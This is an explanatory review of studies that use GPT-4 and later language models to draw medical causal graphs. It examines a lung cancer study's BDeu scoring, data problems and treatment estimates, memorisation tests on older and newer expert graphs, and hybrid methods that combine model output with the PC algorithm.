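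They then tried a single prompt that listed all 18 names and asked for a matrix showing which variables cause which. The published prompt contains no patient data, so GPT-4's answers came from its training text, as in the earlier tests. The prompt included one medical instruction, that mutations don't cause symptoms, which ruled out 27 possible arrows in advance.

GPT-4's reply was partly about diagnosis rather than causation. The reply correctly included the claim that shortness of breath and chest pain "can indicate" the stage of the cancer, but relieving a patient's breathlessness does not shrink the tumour. A causal arrow should therefore run from the stage to the symptom, whereas one based on the reply's wording would run from the symptom to the stage.

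The researchers then prompted GPT-4 to make corrections, with advice from an in-house pathologist. They asked it why age was not a cause of smoking and told it to generate a correct matrix. Next they wrote that "the stage group and smoking should cause some mutation in nsclc". Later they asked it to look again at how mutations affect treatment and survival, and finally told it that treatment should affect survival.

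Two of these corrections matter for the claim about direction. GPT-4's first reply had mutations affecting stage, and the researchers told it that stage should cause mutations. Its original direction may have been closer to the truth, since the mutations that drive lung cancer usually arise early, although tumours gain further mutations as they grow. An intermediate version of the graph also lacked the arrow from treatment to survival, which the paper calls the "most glaring omission". GPT-4 added that arrow because the researchers told it to, and any estimate of a treatment's effect on survival depends on it.

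### What the BDeu score measures

A researcher can compare a graph with data by turning the graph into a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. The BDeu (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform) score measures how probable the patients' records are under a given graph, averaged over the possible values in those tables.

In a made-up example of six patients, all three smokers have a KRAS mutation, as does one of the three non-smokers. BDeu starts with some imaginary patients spread evenly over the four combinations of smoking and mutation status. It then predicts each of the six patients from the imaginary ones and those of the six already seen.

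Suppose the graph has an arrow from smoking to mutation. The first real smoker has a predicted chance of 1/2 of carrying the mutation, because one of the two imaginary smokers has it. The second has a chance of 2/3 and the third 3/4, so the three results together have a probability of 1/4. The same calculation for the non-smokers gives 1/12, and for who smokes in the first place 1/105. Multiplying these gives the probability of all six records:

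| Graph | Calculation | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking → mutation | 1/105 × 1/4 × 1/12 | 1/5,040 | −8.5 |
| Mutation → smoking | 1/84 × 1/20 × 1/3 | 1/5,040 | −8.5 |
| No arrow | 1/105 × 1/84 | 1/8,820 | −9.1 |

Researchers report the logarithm of the BDeu score, so the values are negative and a value closer to zero is better. BDeu correctly gives a better score to a graph that connects smoking and the mutation, but the score is exactly the same whichever direction the connection runs.

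In general, suppose a variable has r possible values and its direct causes have q possible combinations of values. Let n_ij be the number of patients who have combination i of the causes and value j of the variable, let n_i be the total for combination i, and let α be the number of imaginary patients. The standard formula, as Scutari (2017), in *Dirichlet Bayesian Network Scores and the Maximum Relative Entropy Principle*, gives it, multiplies this expression over every combination i:

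Γ(α/q) / Γ(α/q + n_i) × ∏_j [Γ(α/(rq) + n_ij) / Γ(α/(rq))]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The score for the whole graph is the product over all variables, or the sum if the researcher takes logarithms.

Naik and colleagues print something different:

∑_i ∑_j (n_ij + α/r) log[(n_ij + α/r) / (n_i + α)]

This expression has no gamma functions because it uses a single estimate of each probability instead of averaging over the possible values. It also adds α imaginary patients for every combination of causes, whereas the standard formula divides α among the combinations. For the six patients above, it gives −15.90 for smoking → mutation and −15.84 for mutation → smoking, so one direction would score higher for no good reason.

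The published scores can't have come from this formula. Its value always falls as α rises, because each extra imaginary patient adds another negative term, but every score in the paper improves as α rises. The researchers calculated them with pgmpy, a standard software package, so the software probably used the right formula and the paper contains a misprint.

### GPT-4's lead over the algorithms

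The researchers scored five graphs, each with three values of α:

| Graph | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one pair at a time | −4,688 | −4,559 | −4,496 |
| GPT-4, single prompt | −4,263 | −4,203 | −4,179 |
| GPT-4, single prompt with corrections | −4,228 | −4,171 | −4,150 |
| PC algorithm | −6,418 | −6,202 | −6,092 |
| NOTEARS | −7,037 | −6,935 | −6,886 |

The corrections account for little of the lead over PC. At α = 15, the uncorrected graph from the single prompt was already 1,913 points ahead, and the corrections added 29, which on this scale is still strong evidence of a better fit. Naik and colleagues left the two uncorrected GPT-4 graphs out of the shorter version they published at an IEEE health informatics conference in 2024, so its readers can't make this comparison.

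BDeu can be sensitive to α. Scutari describes simulations in which values between 1 and 20 led to graphs with markedly different numbers of arrows, and he advises against using the score on sparse data, where patients fill only a few of the possible combinations. The data here are very sparse for some of the graphs. In the graph from the paired questions, the 16 direct causes of survival have at least 131,072 possible combinations, even without counting age, for only 326 patients. But the five graphs rank in the same order at every value of α, so the choice of α does not explain GPT-4's lead.

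The choice of algorithms for comparison might explain why GPT-4's graph scored higher. Neither PC nor NOTEARS tries to maximise BDeu. PC removes edges by testing for independence, while NOTEARS looks for a simple set of linear equations that reproduces the data with little error. The researchers did not include an obvious alternative, a program that searches for the graph with the best BDeu score. Such a search was feasible for the study's 18 variables, since *A Simple Approach for Finding the Globally Optimal Bayesian Network Structure* (Silander and Myllymäki, 2012) describes a method that finds the best-scoring graph for more than 30. On the same data, it would have scored at least −4,150, because GPT-4's graph would have been one of its candidates. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 outscored two algorithms designed for other goals, not that it fits these data better than causal discovery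 algorithms in general.

NOTEARS is a particularly weak baseline for judging the direction of arrows. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) shows that its results depend heavily on the scale of the data and that it tends to point arrows at the variables with the largest variance. Measuring age in months instead of years could therefore change an arrow's direction. In the lung cancer data, NOTEARS drew arrows from several symptoms to age. Naik and colleagues cite this as evidence that the algorithm can't produce a clinically relevant graph, but the same result would be expected if age had been entered in years and symptoms coded as 0 or 1.

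PC has a different problem. The researchers report that most of the edges from the two algorithms had no direction, but scoring a Bayesian network requires a direction for every edge. They don't explain how they chose the missing directions. A poor choice can give a variable too many direct causes or create colliders that the data contradict, and either would lower the score.

A graph with no arrows would have been a useful baseline too. Its score depends only on how common each value is, and the paper gives those frequencies for 12 of the 18 variables. These 12 would contribute about −2,300. The three symptoms and the gene ROS1, each with two values, would contribute −900 at worst. Age and survival would add another −900 if the researchers divided each into four equal groups. After a small penalty for estimating the frequencies, the total would be about −4,200, close to the −4,150 of GPT-4's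 best graph.

This estimate is rough because the paper does not explain how the researchers grouped age and survival. With ten groups each, the graph with no arrows would score about −4,800, and GPT-4's arrows would look much more useful. But in both cases PC and NOTEARS would have done far worse than no arrows. Unless age and survival had dozens of categories, this suggests a problem with how the researchers ran or scored the two algorithms, and GPT-4's lead of nearly 2,000 points may come more from that problem than from its knowledge of lung cancer.

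### Why a good fit does not confirm direction

BDeu gives smoking → mutation and mutation → smoking equal scores by design. Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (1995), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, developed a family of scores, including BDeu, from the principle that data should not help to distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. The "equivalent" in BDeu's name refers to this property.

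Their proof relies on Chickering (1995), *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, which showed that reversing an arrow from x to y produces an equivalent graph exactly when x and y have the same direct causes, apart from x itself. Chickering also showed that a series of such reversals can turn any graph into any equivalent graph. So to prove that equivalent graphs always get the same score, they only need to show that any such reversal leaves the score unchanged.

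Let R be the causes that x and y share, and let L be a quantity that depends only on how many patients have each combination of values of the variables in brackets. *Learning Bayesian Networks* shows that a variable's contribution to the score is L for the variable together with its causes, divided by L for the causes alone. With the arrow from x to y, the two contributions multiply to

L(x, R)/L(R) × L(x, y, R)/L(x, R) = L(x, y, R)/L(R)

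With the arrow from y to x, they multiply to

L(y, R)/L(R) × L(x, y, R)/L(y, R) = L(x, y, R)/L(R)

The results are identical for any set of patients, however large. An older score called K2 can give different results when an arrow is reversed. For one pair of variables and two observed cases, it gives a probability of 1/18 with the arrow in one direction and 1/24 in the other. The difference comes entirely from K2's starting assumptions, so it is not evidence about causes.

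In GPT-4's reply to the single prompt, treatment and survival have the same causes: age, sex, smoking, stage, weight loss and the nine mutations. The last correction was to add an arrow from treatment to survival. If this were the only change, reversing the arrow would give the same BDeu score, by Chickering's rule. The data could then support a connection between treatment and survival, but not show which affects the other. The other corrections may have changed the causes of either variable, in which case the two directions could score differently in the final graph. Naik and colleagues did not test this by reversing any arrows.

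The BDeu score does depend on the direction of some arrows. Reversing an arrow into a collider whose two causes are unconnected changes the independences the graph implies, and usually the score. Chickering calls an arrow "compelled" if it points the same way in every equivalent graph, and he gives an efficient method for finding all such arrows. Naik and colleagues could have used it to list the arrows whose direction they had a chance of testing with their data. Even those arrows would show causation only if no two variables shared an unmeasured cause. That is hard to assume here because the data include no measure of the patients' general fitness or other illnesses, both of which affect treatment and survival.

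Heckerman and colleagues recognised that x → y and y → x are different claims when the arrows stand for causes. They still thought it reasonable in many cases to assume that data can't distinguish the two, and they linked this assumption to having only non-experimental data. The lung cancer records are all non-experimental.

Testing whether the arrows point the right way requires a reference answer. Doctors who had not seen GPT-4's graph could have drawn their own arrows, and the researchers could have counted how many matched. The researchers could also have checked arrows against the order of events, since chest pain cannot affect a patient's age. GPT-4 would probably have done well on arrows like these, which the early tests suggest are the kind that models recall best. But a researcher can also give this knowledge to an algorithm by forbidding arrows into age and sex. PC and NOTEARS were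 run without it, so the comparison was between GPT-4, which could use the meaning of the column names, and two algorithms that could not.

### The patients behind the score

The researchers started with more than 1,000 patients, of whom 455 had non-small-cell lung cancer, and kept the 326 whose smoking status was recorded. Treatment was unknown or not recorded for 69.3% of them, about 226 people. Of the rest, about 68 had chemotherapy, 23 had targeted therapy (drugs aimed at a particular genetic fault in the tumour) and nine had immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer.

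BDeu assumes complete data, so the calculation probably treated "unknown" as another treatment. That category could include people who had no treatment, people treated at another hospital and people whose chemotherapy was not recorded in the database. Any comparison between chemotherapy and "unknown" therefore partly reflects differences in record keeping.

Some of the other figures are also hard to square with what doctors know about lung cancer:

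| Feature | Share of the 326 patients | Usual share in non-small-cell lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| RET alteration | 42.9% | 1–2% (gene fusions) |
| ALK alteration | 20.6% | about 5% (gene fusions) |
| EGFR mutation | 39.0% | 10–15% in Western patients, 40–50% in East Asian patients |
| KRAS mutation | 27.9% | 25–30% in Western patients with adenocarcinoma, the commonest type |
| Non-smokers | 81.0% | 10–20% (people who never smoked, all lung cancers, United States) |

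The RET figure is more than 20 times too high if it refers to the gene fusions that drive some lung cancers. A likely explanation is that the researchers counted every RET variant in the laboratory reports, including harmless ones. The shares for RET, EGFR, KRAS and ALK support this. They add up to 130%, so at least a tenth of the patients must have had alterations in more than one of these genes, but cancer-driving faults in them rarely occur together. If the columns mix harmless variants with driving ones, an arrow from "RET" to survival doesn't refer to the alteration described in the texts GPT-4 drew on.

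The smoking figure may have a similar cause. If "non-smoker" includes former smokers, 81% is less surprising, but the column then groups someone who quit after 40 years of smoking with someone who never smoked. GPT-4 drew arrows from smoking using only the variable's name, without information about what the column contained.

### Treatment effects beside randomised trials

The researchers used their corrected graph to estimate an average treatment effect for each type of treatment and each of eight genes. For EGFR, the estimated effect is 0.027 for chemotherapy, 0.022 for targeted therapy and 0.004 for immunotherapy.

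It is not clear what these numbers mean. The paper gives the usual definition of an average treatment effect but then describes the figures as comparing people with and without a mutation, which would be the mutation's effect, not the treatment's. The outcome is a "probability of survival", but the paper doesn't state the length of time or describe the control group. If that group was the "unknown" category, it may have included many treated patients. The paper also describes calculating the probability of survival given treatment and mutation. Without adjustment for confounders, that is only an association, and confounding by indication could make an effective drug look useless.

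On the most natural reading, chemotherapy raises the chance of survival by 2.7 percentage points in patients with an EGFR mutation, and targeted therapy raises it by 2.2 points. Randomised trials have found that the mutation matters much more than these figures suggest. The IPASS trial, which Mok and colleagues reported in 2009, compared gefitinib, a drug that blocks EGFR, with chemotherapy in 1,217 East Asian patients with advanced lung cancer. Among patients with an EGFR mutation, gefitinib cut the rate of progression or death by 52%. Among those without one, that rate was nearly three times as high on gefitinib as on chemotherapy, so a doctor who ignored the mutation would give many patients the wrong drug.

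The estimates from the graph show no such pattern. The effect of targeted therapy is 0.022 for EGFR and between 0.016 and 0.024 for the other seven genes, and chemotherapy does better than targeted therapy for every gene. The largest targeted therapy effect is for patients with RET alterations, but it can't reflect treatment aimed at RET, because the data date from 2018 and the first drug designed to target RET was not approved in the United States until 2020.

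The trials do not flatly contradict the ranking of chemotherapy above targeted therapy in the EGFR column. In IPASS, median survival for patients with the mutation was just under 22 months whether they started on chemotherapy or an EGFR drug, largely because many in the chemotherapy group switched to an EGFR drug when their cancer progressed. The outcome in the graph is survival, not progression, so similar figures for the two treatments are possible. ADAURA did find longer survival with an EGFR drug, even though many of its control patients also took one after their cancer returned. Its patients had an EGFR mutation and took either osimertinib, a newer EGFR drug, or a placebo after surgery for earlier-stage cancer. After five years, 88% of the osimertinib group and 78% of the placebo group were alive. These patients were healthier than most of the 326, but the difference of 10 percentage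 points was measured against a defined control group over a defined period.

One result does agree with outside evidence. The paper estimates that immunotherapy has its smallest effect in patients with EGFR mutations and its largest in those with KRAS mutations, and trials have generally found that EGFR-mutated tumours respond poorly to it. But only nine patients had immunotherapy. About 6% of the whole group had an FGFR1 alteration, so fewer than one of those nine would be expected to have it, yet the paper reports the effect of immunotherapy in such patients as 0.005502. With so few patients, that figure mostly reflects the structure of the graph and the imaginary patients that BDeu adds. The paper gives no confidence intervals, which would have shown how uncertain the estimate is.

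Naik and colleagues acknowledge that 18 variables may oversimplify the disease and that their 2018 data may lack some genes that now matter. They also note the absence of PD-L1 and tumour mutational burden, two markers that help doctors predict who will respond to immunotherapy. They do not discuss the missing treatments or BDeu's inability to separate equivalent graphs. The last limitation they give is that GPT-4 was a general-purpose model, and they suggest trying models trained on medical literature, such as Med-PaLM and BioGPT. General models have since improved a great deal, so a newer one might well draw a better graph from the same 18 names, but scoring it on these 326 records would run into the same problems.

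## Alzheimer's and COVID-19 graphs published after the model was trained

Naik and colleagues had no agreed graph of lung cancer to compare with GPT-4's. Researchers can avoid that problem by using a published expert graph, but the model may have read it in training. In October 2025, Srivastava and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by testing GPT-4 on expert graphs published after its training text ended in 2021.

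### Had GPT-4 memorised the usual tests?

The researchers first checked how well GPT-4 knew the older graphs, which many studies take from a public collection called bnlearn. Its Asia graph dates from 1988 and has eight variables and eight edges, which connect smoking and a visit to Asia with lung diseases and their symptoms. Its Cancer graph, which has five variables, is different from the one in the GPT-3 tests. The Child graph covers heart disease in newborns, and the Alarm graph covers the monitoring of patients under anaesthetic.

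The team gave GPT-4 the name of a graph and asked it to fill in what was missing. In one test it had to name the variables. In another it saw all the variables and had to supply the edges, and in a third it saw part of the graph and had to supply the rest. The researchers ran each test with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the material already filled in. With nothing filled in, GPT-4's F1 on the first two tests was:

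| Graph | Naming the variables | Supplying the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 75% | 100% |
| Cancer | 100% | 100% |
| Child | 100% | 44% |
| Alarm | 100% | 49% |
| Alzheimer's (new) | 0% | 0% |
| COVID-19, respiratory (new) | 0% | 0% |
| COVID-19, complications (new) | 0% | 0% |

Naming a network's variables is a better test of memorisation than supplying its edges. Nobody could work out from medical knowledge alone which 20 variables are in the Child network, yet GPT-4 listed them all. Anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer could draw some of the edges in Asia and Cancer. But GPT-4 also exactly reproduced the edges to and from an artificial variable in Asia, "either tuberculosis or lung cancer", through which both diseases affect breathing and the chest X-ray.

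Some of the scores are erratic. When GPT-4 received a quarter of the variables in Child, its F1 score for naming the others fell from 100% to 11%, although the extra information should have helped.

The zeros for the new graphs are consistent with their publication dates, but they are a poor measure of what GPT-4 had learned. It supplied no correct edges for the Alzheimer's graph in this test, yet it found nine when the same researchers asked about the same variables in another way. It may have failed to recognise the dataset and given no usable list. One result also points towards memorisation, because GPT-4 correctly named all the remaining respiratory COVID-19 variables when it was given three quarters of them and the edges between them. Only about three were left, however, so it may have guessed well. Srivastava and colleagues accept that their tests cannot rule out memorisation, and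 the publication dates are better evidence against it.

### How experts drew the new graphs

Abdulaal, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues developed the Alzheimer's graph with five specialists in neurology or neuroradiology for *Causal Modelling Agents* (2024). Nine of its 11 variables describe the patient: age, sex, education, the risk gene APOE4, two proteins that build up in the disease (amyloid and tau), the volumes of the brain and its fluid-filled ventricles, and a cognitive test score. The other two are the MRI image and the number of the slice it shows.

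The graph has 19 edges, each backed by at least two of the five experts. An edge can therefore count as correct even if three experts left it out. Srivastava and colleagues mention substantial disagreement among the experts but don't report how well any one expert's graph would have scored against the consensus, so it is hard to know what a good score for a model would be.

The experts may also have missed a real effect. None of them drew an edge from sex to tau, but GPT-4 usually proposed one when Abdulaal and colleagues asked about that pair. Abdulaal and colleagues cite laboratory work from 2022 on a gene on the X chromosome that is more active in females and increases the build-up of tau. That work appeared after GPT-4's training text ended, but earlier papers had discussed sex differences in tau, so GPT-4 may have been recalling those. In either case, the edge would be marked as a mistake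 when scored against the experts' graph.

Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the two COVID-19 graphs in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*. They began in 2020, when no large patient datasets were public and early reports sometimes conflicted. In all, 35 experts spent 126 hours in online meetings. For each graph, the organisers drafted a version from the literature, and 7 to 12 specialists revised it in a two-hour workshop. The organisers usually took one variable at a time and asked what directly caused it and what it directly affected. If the experts inserted a new variable between two others, the organisers asked whether to remove the original edge between those two. They then reviewed the result with individual experts, most of whom had not helped to draw it.

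The version of the respiratory graph that Srivastava and colleagues used has 11 variables and 20 edges. It covers the infection from viral entry to lung failure and symptoms. The complications graph adds the heart, liver, kidneys and blood vessels, and has 63 variables and 138 edges.

When experts thought that two variables in these graphs affected each other, the organisers kept only one direction, choosing one that created no loop and was the earlier, quicker or stronger influence. A model that gave the opposite direction would lose a point for an answer the experts had accepted. Both graphs also leave out age, other illnesses and vaccination, which strongly affect how ill people become. An analyst estimating a treatment's effect would need to adjust for confounders like these, so the graphs test knowledge of how the disease works more than knowledge of what to adjust for.

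GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied the finished graphs, because they were published after its training text ended, but it could still have recalled many of the individual edges from earlier publications. Doctors knew long before 2021 that the brain shrinks with age, and they had published a great deal about COVID-19 by the time the training text ended.

### GPT-4's answers without data

GPT-4 did best with a procedure from the 2024 paper that had found pair-by-pair questions impractical on the nerve pain graph. It first picked out the variables that none of the others caused. It then listed the direct effects of each of those, then the effects of those effects, and so on through the graph. It saw no patient data. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

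| Graph | Edges in the reference | Claimed | Right | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 93% |
| COVID-19, respiratory | 20 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 60% |
| Alzheimer's | 19 | 13 | 9 | 10 | 56% |
| COVID-19, complications | 138 | about 90 | 5 or 6 | 132 or 133 | 5% |

On the respiratory graph, nine of the ten edges GPT-4 proposed were correct (90% precision), but it missed 11 others (45% recall), which a reviewer would have had to identify without its help. Adding simulated patient data raised F1 on both of the smaller medical graphs.

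GPT-4's precision on the complications graph was 6%, close to the result of guessing. The graph's 63 variables allow 3,906 possible arrows, of which 138 are in the reference, so 3.5% of arrows drawn at random would be right. Srivastava and colleagues think GPT-4 lost context as it moved further into the graph. The statistical algorithms they tried on simulated data did about as badly, with F1 scores of 7% or less.

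GPT-4 also did badly on the Alzheimer's graph when the researchers asked about one pair of variables at a time. It proposed about 35 edges and got six right, no better than drawing arrows at random. That score is hard to believe for a model with considerable knowledge of the disease, and other researchers have since obtained much better results with similar questions. The wording of the questions or the handling of the answers may have caused the low score.

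Srivastava and colleagues interpret the fall from 93% on Asia to 56% on Alzheimer's as a sign that the older tests overstate what language models can do. The memorisation results support this interpretation, but Asia is also an easier graph. It has fewer edges and describes textbook relations, whereas specialists disagreed about what belonged in the Alzheimer's graph. Comparing models that could and could not have seen the same graph in training would separate the effects of novelty and difficulty.

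The team came close to making this comparison when it tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1, both released after the graphs were public, on the new graphs. GPT-4-Turbo did better than GPT-4 on Alzheimer's and slightly worse on respiratory COVID-19, so scores did not generally jump after publication. The researchers explain this by arguing that a model memorises a graph only if it recurs often in the training text. That is consistent with the experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which a model became more accurate on invented causal relations the more often its training text repeated them.

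Abdulaal and colleagues had already tested GPT-4 on the Alzheimer's graph and obtained a much higher score. They counted the edges in which GPT-4's graph differed from the reference and divided by the count for a graph of the same size with every edge wrong. If a model claims P edges, the reference has T, and R of the claims are right, this ratio is

(P + T − 2R) / (P + T) = 1 − F1

GPT-4's ratio was 0.27, so its F1 was about 73%. It predicted 23 edges, of which about 15 must have been correct, compared with nine of 13 in the later study. Both teams used versions of GPT-4 whose training text ended in 2021, so the 17-percentage-point difference in F1 probably comes mostly from how they prompted the model.

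### Recalling causes or reasoning about them

Zečević and colleagues' "causal parrots" objection to the early tests applies to these results too. On their view, GPT-4 got nine edges right on respiratory COVID-19 only by summarising what doctors had written by 2021.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make a similar case. They argue that models retrieve known causal relations but don't deduce new ones. Their theoretical argument is that language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, but a sentence such as "the school closed because it rained" puts the effect before the cause. This makes word order a poor guide to causation, but it doesn't follow that models depend on word order. Chi and colleagues accept that a model may still get a relation right if it has seen it expressed in many ways.

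Chi and colleagues also wrote questions based on news from 2024, published after their four models' training data ended. All four models did worse on these than on older sets of questions, and Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, scored below 70% on the hard version. Chi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the novelty of the material, but they also designed the hard version to include misleading causal relations, which could lower scores even on familiar topics. The questions weren't medical, and all four models are now old.

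Corr2Cause, the test by Jin and colleagues introduced earlier, uses abstract variables so that a model cannot answer by recalling facts. For example, suppose there are no hidden common causes, and A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other. The only possible graph is A → C ← B, so the statement "A directly causes C" is true. If A and B are also correlated, but become independent when C is held fixed, three equivalent graphs fit. A causes C in only one of them, so the statement no longer follows.

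The early models did little better than chance on the test. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, note that performance also collapsed when researchers changed details such as the names of the variables. Renaming A as D doesn't change the logic, so these models had probably learned surface features of the questions.

Later systems such as o3-mini have largely overturned the first of these results. Recall of causal facts can't explain the improvement, although o3-mini's prompts did tell it which method to use. In Roy and Parbhoo's system, the model only answers yes/no questions, such as whether one variable changes when someone sets the value of another, and a separate program uses the answers to choose between graphs. Correct answers contain information that correlations lack, so the system's success is not evidence that the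 model can infer causes from correlations alone.

There are two replies to the "parrots" argument. The first is that models can learn more than facts. Abdulaal and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues (2023), whose AI agents passively observed and learned general strategies for finding causes, then applied them to new problems when they could experiment. But a model that sees only the names of medical variables cannot experiment. The second reply is that recall is useful whether or not it counts as reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues add that tests that exclude real-world knowledge cannot show how much a model would help a scientist, who has no reason to hide the variables' names. Even if both replies are right, the model's only evidence about patients is what people have written, however well it follows causal logic.

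### Newer models on medical graphs

*Beyond Correlation* (2025), a paper on AI agents for biomedical research, calls for tests on datasets created after a model's training cutoff. Three more recent studies give some idea of how newer models perform, but none establishes how much the models have improved on unfamiliar medical graphs.

Patel and colleagues reported the highest scores, with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 close to 100% on a version of F1 that can penalise a model for being unsure. The researchers asked each model how likely an edge was and, separately, how likely its absence was, and they recorded "uncertain" if the answers conflicted or were too close. Counting these cases as errors instead of ignoring them lowered GPT-4o's score by 29 percentage points and that of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, by 44, but barely changed GPT-5.2's.

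However, the only graph in these experiments was Asia, which GPT-4 had already reproduced in full. Some of the prompts also included part of the answer. GPT-4.1-mini scored 29% from the variable names alone and 84% when the prompt added descriptions and hints about the graph's structure. The smaller models often predicted too many edges. Some included a direct edge from smoking to shortness of breath, even when the prompt included an explanation that smoking acts through lung disease. GPT-5.2 clearly did better than the others, but its near-perfect score on Asia is weak evidence of how it would do on a new disease.

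In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (August 2026), Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues returned to the Alzheimer's graph with a new method but an older model, GPT-4o-mini from July 2024. They asked the model for three complete graphs and ranked them by a fixed rule that rewards graphs without loops and penalises those with too many or too few edges. The model then merged the best two and made cautious corrections, and a program removed any remaining loops.

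Several studies have now tested models on the Alzheimer's graph without giving them patient data:

| Study | Model | How the researchers asked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | GPT-4 | From the variables alone | about 73% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-4 | One pair at a time | 22% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-4 | From causes to effects | 56% |
| Nagesh and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | One pair at a time | 59% |
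| Nagesh and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | From causes to effects | 65% |
| Nagesh and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Several whole graphs, then merged | 69% |

The figures for GPT-4o-mini are averages of five runs, and the gap between its best two methods is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4, so its lead on pair-by-pair questions is unlikely to reflect greater medical knowledge. Scores for the same graph vary so much between studies that a later model's higher score could easily come from a better prompt.

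GPT-4o-mini did not do better on the older, widely copied graphs either. Its F1 with the whole-graph method averaged 66% in three repeat runs on Asia and 30% on Child. If leakage were the main influence on its scores, both should have been easier than Alzheimer's. Srivastava and colleagues note that memorisation depends on a model's size, so GPT-4o-mini may have memorised less of the older graphs than GPT-4 did. Leakage is also possible on Alzheimer's, because that graph was public before GPT-4o-mini came out. Nagesh and colleagues describe the graph only as "less exposed" than the others.

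The researchers also checked whether the graphs could be used to estimate the effect of sex on the cognitive test score. In the reference graph, sex affects the score only through brain volume, and the researchers used simulated data to estimate this effect as −0.57. Their whole-graph method had the best F1, but it lost the path in all five runs. In four of them sex had no edges at all, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. The missing edge from sex to brain volume was only one of 19, but losing it removed the whole effect. In the correction step, the researchers had told the model to remove weakly justified edges, and in three runs it deleted every edge from sex that had survived the merging. Across all three methods, only three of 15 runs led to the correct conclusion that the effect was negative. In one pair-by-pair run, an invented direct edge from sex to the test score made the effect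 look positive.

In *Causal Models with Tiny Data*, Singh, Mathur and colleagues tested newer models on a less familiar subject, dementia in rural and Indigenous communities in the United States and Canada. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 nine variables, including the burden on the caregiver and the patient's "life-space", a measure of how far and how often the patient gets about. The three models agreed on six edges. Experts drew five of the same edges but reversed the sixth, with the caregiver's burden affecting life-space rather than life-space affecting the burden. Singh and colleagues suggest that both directions may be true at different times, which a graph without loops can show only if it includes each variable more than once.

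The experts appear to have drawn their graph for this study, so the models probably had not seen it, although Singh and colleagues don't discuss leakage. Agreement on five of six edges is encouraging, but it isn't comparable with the F1 scores above. It covers only edges that all three models proposed, which are likely the most obvious ones, and excludes those that the experts drew and the models missed. The models largely left out the effects of sex and education, which the experts considered important. The researchers had records from only 20 patients to judge between the models and the experts. When they deleted the edges that those records did not support, fewer than three remained in each graph, including the experts' own.

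## Combining a model's answers with patient data

A language model that sees only variable names can't check whether a relation holds in a particular group of patients. The PC algorithm can test this using patient records, but it leaves many edges without a direction and makes mistakes when it has few records. Several research groups have therefore combined the two. Their methods differ mainly in how they resolve conflicts between the model's answers and the data, which determines whether more data can correct the model's mistakes.

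### How a model's graph steers the PC algorithm

After testing GPT-4 on the new Alzheimer's and COVID-19 graphs, Srivastava and colleagues combined it with the PC algorithm. GPT-4 first draws a graph from the variable names, working from causes to effects. The PC algorithm then runs on the data, with one change to each of its two stages. In the first stage, it keeps every edge that GPT-4 drew, even if a test finds the two variables independent. In the second, it starts with the directions GPT-4 chose and applies its own rules only to the remaining edges.

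In the first section's example, an inherited variant and an infection each cause inflammation, which causes fever. Suppose a model correctly draws an arrow from inflammation to fever but also adds a direct arrow from the variant to fever. PC alone would remove the direct arrow, because the variant and fever are independent among patients with equal inflammation. The combined method protects it, so it stays in the graph however many patients the researchers add. Protection is useful when there are too few patients for a test to detect a weak but real association.

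The directions matter more in the example of severity, treatment and death, where PC alone outputs a triangle with no arrowheads. If a model supplies severity → treatment and treatment → death, PC's rules add severity → death, because the opposite direction would complete a loop. But if the hospital recorded severity after the treatment decision, the first arrow is backwards. An analyst couldn't detect this error from the data, and adjusting for severity would lead them to conclude wrongly that a harmful treatment saves lives.

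### Results on simulated patients

Srivastava and colleagues did not use patient records for the three medical graphs. They simulated data from the experts' graphs, making each variable a function of its direct causes plus random noise. One version had straight-line relations and the other had curved ones. They also ran PC with two independence tests: Fisher's z-test, which suits straight-line relations, and a kernel test, which can detect curved ones. The F1 scores were:

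| Graph | Relations in the data | GPT-4 alone | PC alone (better test) | Combined, Fisher's test | Combined, kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | Curved | 60% | 15% | 71% | 60% |
| Alzheimer's | Curved | 56% | 51% | 66% | 73% |
| COVID-19, complications | Curved | 5% | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| COVID-19, respiratory | Straight-line | 60% | 37% | 56% | 61% |
| Alzheimer's | Straight-line | 56% | 48% | 60% | 68% |
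| COVID-19, complications | Straight-line | 5% | 3% | 6% | 5% |

The best results were 71% on respiratory COVID-19 and 73% on Alzheimer's. On the respiratory graph, GPT-4 alone had found 9 of the 20 edges and added one false edge, while the combination found 16 and added nine false edges. For a researcher who can review the graph, the extra correct edges are probably worth the extra false ones. PC alone had found at most two of the 20, so the gain did not come from just adding its edges to GPT-4's. It may have come from PC's rules, which can determine the direction of more edges once some directions are set.

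On the complications graph, where most of GPT-4's edges were wrong, the method protected its mistakes and gained almost nothing.

The 71% and 73% are each the better of two results, and a researcher studying a new disease would not know which test to choose. Choosing the test designed for the type of data would not have helped on respiratory COVID-19, where F1 stayed at 60% with curved relations and fell to 56% with straight-line ones. When the team varied the simulation in other ways, F1 ranged from 62% to 70% on that graph and from 54% to 68% on the Alzheimer's graph. The combination therefore usually beat GPT-4 alone, but often by less than in the best results.

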